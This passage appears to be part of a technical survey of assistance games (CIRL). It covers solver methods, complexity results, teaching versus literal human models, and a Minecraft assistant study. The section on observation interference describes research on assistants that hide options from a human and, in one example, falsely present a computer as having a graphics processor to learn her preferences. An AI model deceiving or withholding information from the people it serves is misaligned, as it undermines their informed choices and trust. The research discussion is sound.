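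Some of the benefit remains without a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a grid game in which the robot used ordinary IRL and so assumed the human was an expert acting in isolation. One of two simulated humans steered for the first half of the game, and the robot took over for the second. The first human, an expert of the kind the robot assumed, went to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned about little else. The second knew how the robot learned. She chose a route that balanced her own reward against how well it conveyed the features she valued, and in one example she visited both rewarding areas.

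Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, her teaching reduced the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing $\theta$. Regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did. She had to know how the robot would interpret what she did, though the robot did not need to know that she was teaching. The experiment involved no real people, so it shows how much teaching could help but not whether people would teach this way.

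### Private information beyond θ

The reduction also depends on both players seeing the whole state and each other's actions. If the robot also had a private sensor that gave one yes-or-no reading per step, it would have 32 possible private histories after five readings. With three actions, there would then be $3^{32}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$, prescriptions for the robot alone, compared with three in a CIRL game. The coordinator argument would still be valid, but the hidden state would have to include the readings.

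Private information is harmless as long as a player's current private state makes its private past irrelevant. The control-sharing model allows every controller to have a local state that changes over time. A human whose $\theta$ drifted, or a robot with its own private state, could still fit the model if independent random influences drove the two local states and neither affected how the world state evolved.

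*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case, in which each player receives its own, possibly incomplete, observations of the world. "Assistance game" is a common name for CIRL games and their extensions. These partially observable games are as general as two-agent Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard and the advantage of the CIRL reduction is lost.

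Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what she sees. They say an action interferes if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given her strictly more information. In one example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her system, and it can influence her only by hiding entries from the list. The best it can do is hide the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal policy pair requires interference.

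The common information approach makes this less paradoxical. The assistant now has private information, so its prescription is a function from the set of compatible versions to the list it shows. A human who knows that prescription learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, just as the robot learns from two staples. Emmons and colleagues reach a matching result with a second definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's policy as a whole and assumes that the human knows that policy. There is always an optimal pair of policies without interference by this definition.

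They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. For example, an assistant might install software, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no logs unless the assistant turns logging on. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so she should not run it and earns nothing. With a log, she runs it only after a success and earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on even though this reveals its failures.

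A simulation shows the trade-off between these cases. A human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. For each product, she sees one number and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can also hide products from her. If it sees none of its numbers, every product it hides lowers the average reward. The more of its numbers it sees, the more products it should hide, until hiding another would remove too much of her information.

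The assistant may also interfere to learn about the human, which again raises the problem of prior agreement. Suppose the human is choosing between two computers, neither of which has a graphics processor. She cares a great deal about having one and only slightly about the brand of the main chip. The assistant will later choose a computer for her. If she picks her favourite, it learns only which brand she prefers. By falsely presenting one computer as having a graphics processor, it can learn whether she wants one. An honest optimal policy pair also exists, in which she picks the first computer to signal that she wants a graphics processor and the second to signal that she does not. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore her preference between the computers.

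Free communication in both directions also removes this incentive, and if the players share everything they know, the game is a POMDP again. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take people time and effort and the recipient may misunderstand them.

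## What it costs to solve the reduced problem

The coordinator's POMDP for a CIRL game has few hidden states but $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$ actions, one for each combination of a prescription for the human and an action for the robot. In the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, each player can prepare one of the ingredients or wait, so with two ingredients each player has three actions. Two possible recipes give 27 combinations, six give 2,187, and twenty would give about 10 billion. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed that a solver does not have to try the prescriptions. It still has to search through the robot's plans, which remains hard in general.

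### One small maximum for each θ

Exact POMDP solvers work with conditional plans. For the robot, a conditional plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the human may take. The solver stores each plan's value as a list of numbers called an α-vector. Its entry $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ is the expected total reward of following $\sigma$ from world state $s$ if the human's parameter is $\theta$. At belief $b$, the plan's value is the weighted average $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$. The solver starts with plans for the last step and works backward, building longer plans from shorter ones and discarding those that are not the best at any belief.

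Suppose the robot follows $\sigma$ and the human, whose parameter is $\theta$, takes action $a^H$. The expected total reward is

$$Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H) = R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \lambda \sum_{s'} T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

A standard solver combines $\sigma$ with every prescription $\gamma^H$ and computes an α-vector for each combination. At belief $b$, a combination is worth $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\gamma^H(\theta))$. Each term of this sum contains the prescribed action for only one value of $\theta$, so the best prescription simply takes the best action for each $\theta$:

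$$\max_{\gamma^H} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\gamma^H(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

The best action for a given $\theta$ is the same at every belief, so Malik and colleagues compute a single α-vector for each plan, with entries $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)$.

The maximum splits this way only because the calculation holds the robot's plan fixed. In the equation for $V(s,b)$ in the previous section, changing the human's action for one $\theta$ changes what the robot infers from that action, and so how it behaves toward her under other values of $\theta$. A conditional plan already specifies the robot's reaction to each action, so the belief matters only when the solver compares plans. The method also requires that the human knows $\theta$ and sees the whole state, because she must pick the best action for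 each hidden state.

Finding the human's best response to a fixed robot plan resembles one round of the person-by-person approach, but the solver repeats this for every robot plan that could be optimal, so it cannot get stuck at a poor pair of plans. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal (Theorem 1) and that the new update cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ (Theorem 2).

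The three-value paperclip game shows the reduction in computation. In one plan, the robot makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, 90 paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 of each after one of each. At $\theta = 0.48$, the total reward is 47.84 if the human makes two staples, 51 for one of each, and 44.16 for two paperclips, so the human should make one of each. The same comparison shows that the human should make two staples at $\theta = 0.1$ and two paperclips at $\theta = 0.9$. Comparing three actions at each of three values takes nine evaluations and finds the best of the 27 prescriptions for this plan, which has an average reward of 72.2.

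The robot also has 27 plans, because it can react to each of her three choices in three ways, and the solver still has to compare them.

### Results in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested the update on the kitchen game in 2018. The players earn 1 if they prepare the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise, and the robot starts out considering all the recipes equally likely. With two ingredients, exact solvers took the following times:

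| Possible recipes | Actions in the coordinator's POMDP | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times faster, although Theorem 2 accounts for a factor of only 27 per step. The standard solver also has to compare all the surplus plans before discarding them, which probably explains much of the difference. Extra ingredients increase the computation more than extra recipes do, because they give the human more actions and each robot plan then needs more continuations. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

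For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted POMCP, an algorithm that simulates many games and builds a search tree from the results. Their version also estimates the value of each human action for each $\theta$ at each point in the tree, and the simulated human uses these estimates to choose actions. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulated games, their version reached an average value of 0.63. Ordinary POMCP reached 0.43, and a variant for teams whose members see each other's actions reached 0.51, though the spreads of the three results overlap. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the new version solved the game within 30,000 simulations.

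In some solutions, the human teaches the robot in unexpected ways. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste a turn if she were working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. If she prepared bread or meat instead, the robot couldn't tell which recipe she wanted, since both use those ingredients.

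### Humans who make mistakes

The same update can handle a human who does not always choose the best action. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she chooses each one:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi\big(a^H \mid Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\cdot)\big)\,Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

If she is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_\sigma)$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In the paperclip example with $\theta = 0.48$, she makes one of each with probability 0.96 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 if $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expected total is 48.4 instead of 51.

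The solver has to know how the human's choices depend on the values of her actions, including the size of $\beta$. It looks for a good robot plan given how she will respond to it, so it no longer computes the best policy pair.

The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over either, because it relies on the maximum. Suppose a human with $\beta = 0.5$ has two actions, worth 10 and 0. She earns 9.93 on average. If the robot responds more helpfully to the worse action, raising its value to 5, she chooses that action more often and her average falls to 9.62. A solver that discards inferior continuations may therefore discard part of the best plan.

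In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired several kinds of robot and human. When the human taught, as she does in the optimal pair, the players prepared the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she was only Boltzmann-rational. When she acted as an expert in isolation, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if she also made mistakes. The robot's expectations made less difference. Averaged over all the humans, the success rate was 76.5% for a robot that expected a rational teacher and 76.2% for one that expected a rational expert in isolation.

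### Do people teach?

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant played with a robot that expected to be taught and with one that did not. The robot that expected to be taught did significantly better only in games with five recipes, but ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. The study is weak evidence that people teach spontaneously, because the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught.

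Milli and Dragan (2019) object in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that robots are fragile if they expect people to teach them. In one example, a robot does not know whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a teacher would cross the grass to show it, while someone who is not teaching would be equally likely to take the pavement. If a robot that expects teaching sees a person take the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden. A "literal" robot, which assumes that the person acts as if alone, would only lower its probability that the grass is allowed from one half to one third.

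Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, a teaching human paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human paired with a robot that expects teaching. The teaching human adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. A literal human does at least as well with the literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

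They then reanalysed routes that 60 people had taken through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some participants only had to earn points, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. Of those asked to teach, 70.0% fitted a model of teaching better than a model of literal behaviour. Yet even with their routes, the robot that expected teaching was slightly worse at working out which colours were safe than the robot that expected literal behaviour, though the difference was not significant. It did better with simulated humans who followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was how real people depart from that model. Simulating a mixture of teachers and non-teachers reproduced only part of the drop in accuracy.

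Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a robot that expects teaching gives the human more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to a structure, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If she places her block at the side, she could want either shape. If a literal robot initially gives A a probability of $b$, seeing that block raises the probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational the robot assumes she is. When $b$ is below 1/3, this is below 1/2, so the robot completes B whatever she does. A robot that expects teaching takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B, so she can get either shape.

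The same example also supports Milli and Dragan's objection. If $b = 0.2$, the literal robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right if the human teaches, but it is right only 60% of the time if she doesn't and places her block at random when she wants B. At this value of $b$, the robot that expects teaching is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach.

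A human who wants B may have little reason to care where her block goes if the literal robot will build B anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that the robot sometimes errs, which makes her prefer the top, but the advantage of placing her block there shrinks exponentially as the errors become rarer. They tested their method in simulation, not with people.

### Choosing the robot's plan

Even if the human is perfectly rational and follows the agreed plan, someone still has to find the robot's best plan. In a one-round game where the human acts first, the robot has $|A^R|^{|A^H|}$ plans. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can reliably find even a nearly optimal one. The paper studies one-round games repeated many times, with a $\theta$ that can change from round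 to round.

Their proof begins with a single round in which $\theta$ comes from a known distribution. It uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose $k$ sets from a collection that together contain as many elements as possible. Suppose a robot can cook any of 40 menus, each of which suits some of the equally likely tastes a human might have. The players earn 1 if the menu suits her. She has five buttons that only send a signal. The robot's plan assigns a menu to each button, and she presses one whose menu she likes. The best plan therefore uses the five menus that together suit the most tastes, which is one of 658,008 possible sets of five.

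Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The same limit therefore applies to finding a good policy pair, even when all rewards are 0 or 1. The human's part in the menu game is trivial, so the difficulty is all in choosing the robot's plan, and the update of Malik and colleagues does not reduce it. For the repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that efficient algorithms cannot learn to beat 63% of the best fixed policy pair unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

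Efficient algorithms can reach 63% of the best pair's total reward, because each additional pairing of a human action with a robot reaction helps less the more pairings the players already have. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that let the human and the robot learn separately. The human computes a joint policy, plays her part of it and changes it only rarely, while the robot learns which reaction to each of her actions earns the most. After $T$ rounds, their total reward falls short of 63% of the best pair's total by at most an amount that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the guaranteed shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new policy for the robot, the shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the guaranteed shortfall per round.

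The robot in this model sees the reward after each round, unlike a robot in a CIRL game. The human also has to run her half of the algorithm.

### Games that are easy to solve

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games that avoids this difficulty. In these "action-separable" games, every $\theta$ has human actions that signal it, no action signals two values, and signalling does not reduce the players' reward. One round of best responses, starting from a human who acts as if alone, then produces an optimal policy pair, which does as well as if the robot had known $\theta$ from the start. Given the value of each action pair when the robot knows $\theta$, the remaining computation takes time proportional to $|\Theta|\cdot|A^H|\cdot|A^R|$.

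The block-building game belongs to this class, but the paperclip game falls just outside it, because signalling that $\theta = 0.48$ reduces the human's reward by 0.04. The menu game cannot belong to it if there are more than five tastes, because the human has only five buttons.

### Learning to help a fixed human

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, handle a far larger game by giving up the search for the best policy pair. In a version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, too many to compute even one small maximum for each. They instead fix a model of the human and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, which amounts to one round of the person-by-person approach. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position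 and what the human will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

The players need no prior agreement if the model of human behavior matches how people already act, but the result depends heavily on which model is used. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two chose actions to maximize reward, and one of those two was approximately Boltzmann-rational. These two were the worst at predicting what real players did, and they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. They also produced the worst assistants, which is a reason not to rely on the Boltzmann model in a task this complex. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants.

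When one of these combined models played the human, the trained assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested it with 16 people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.
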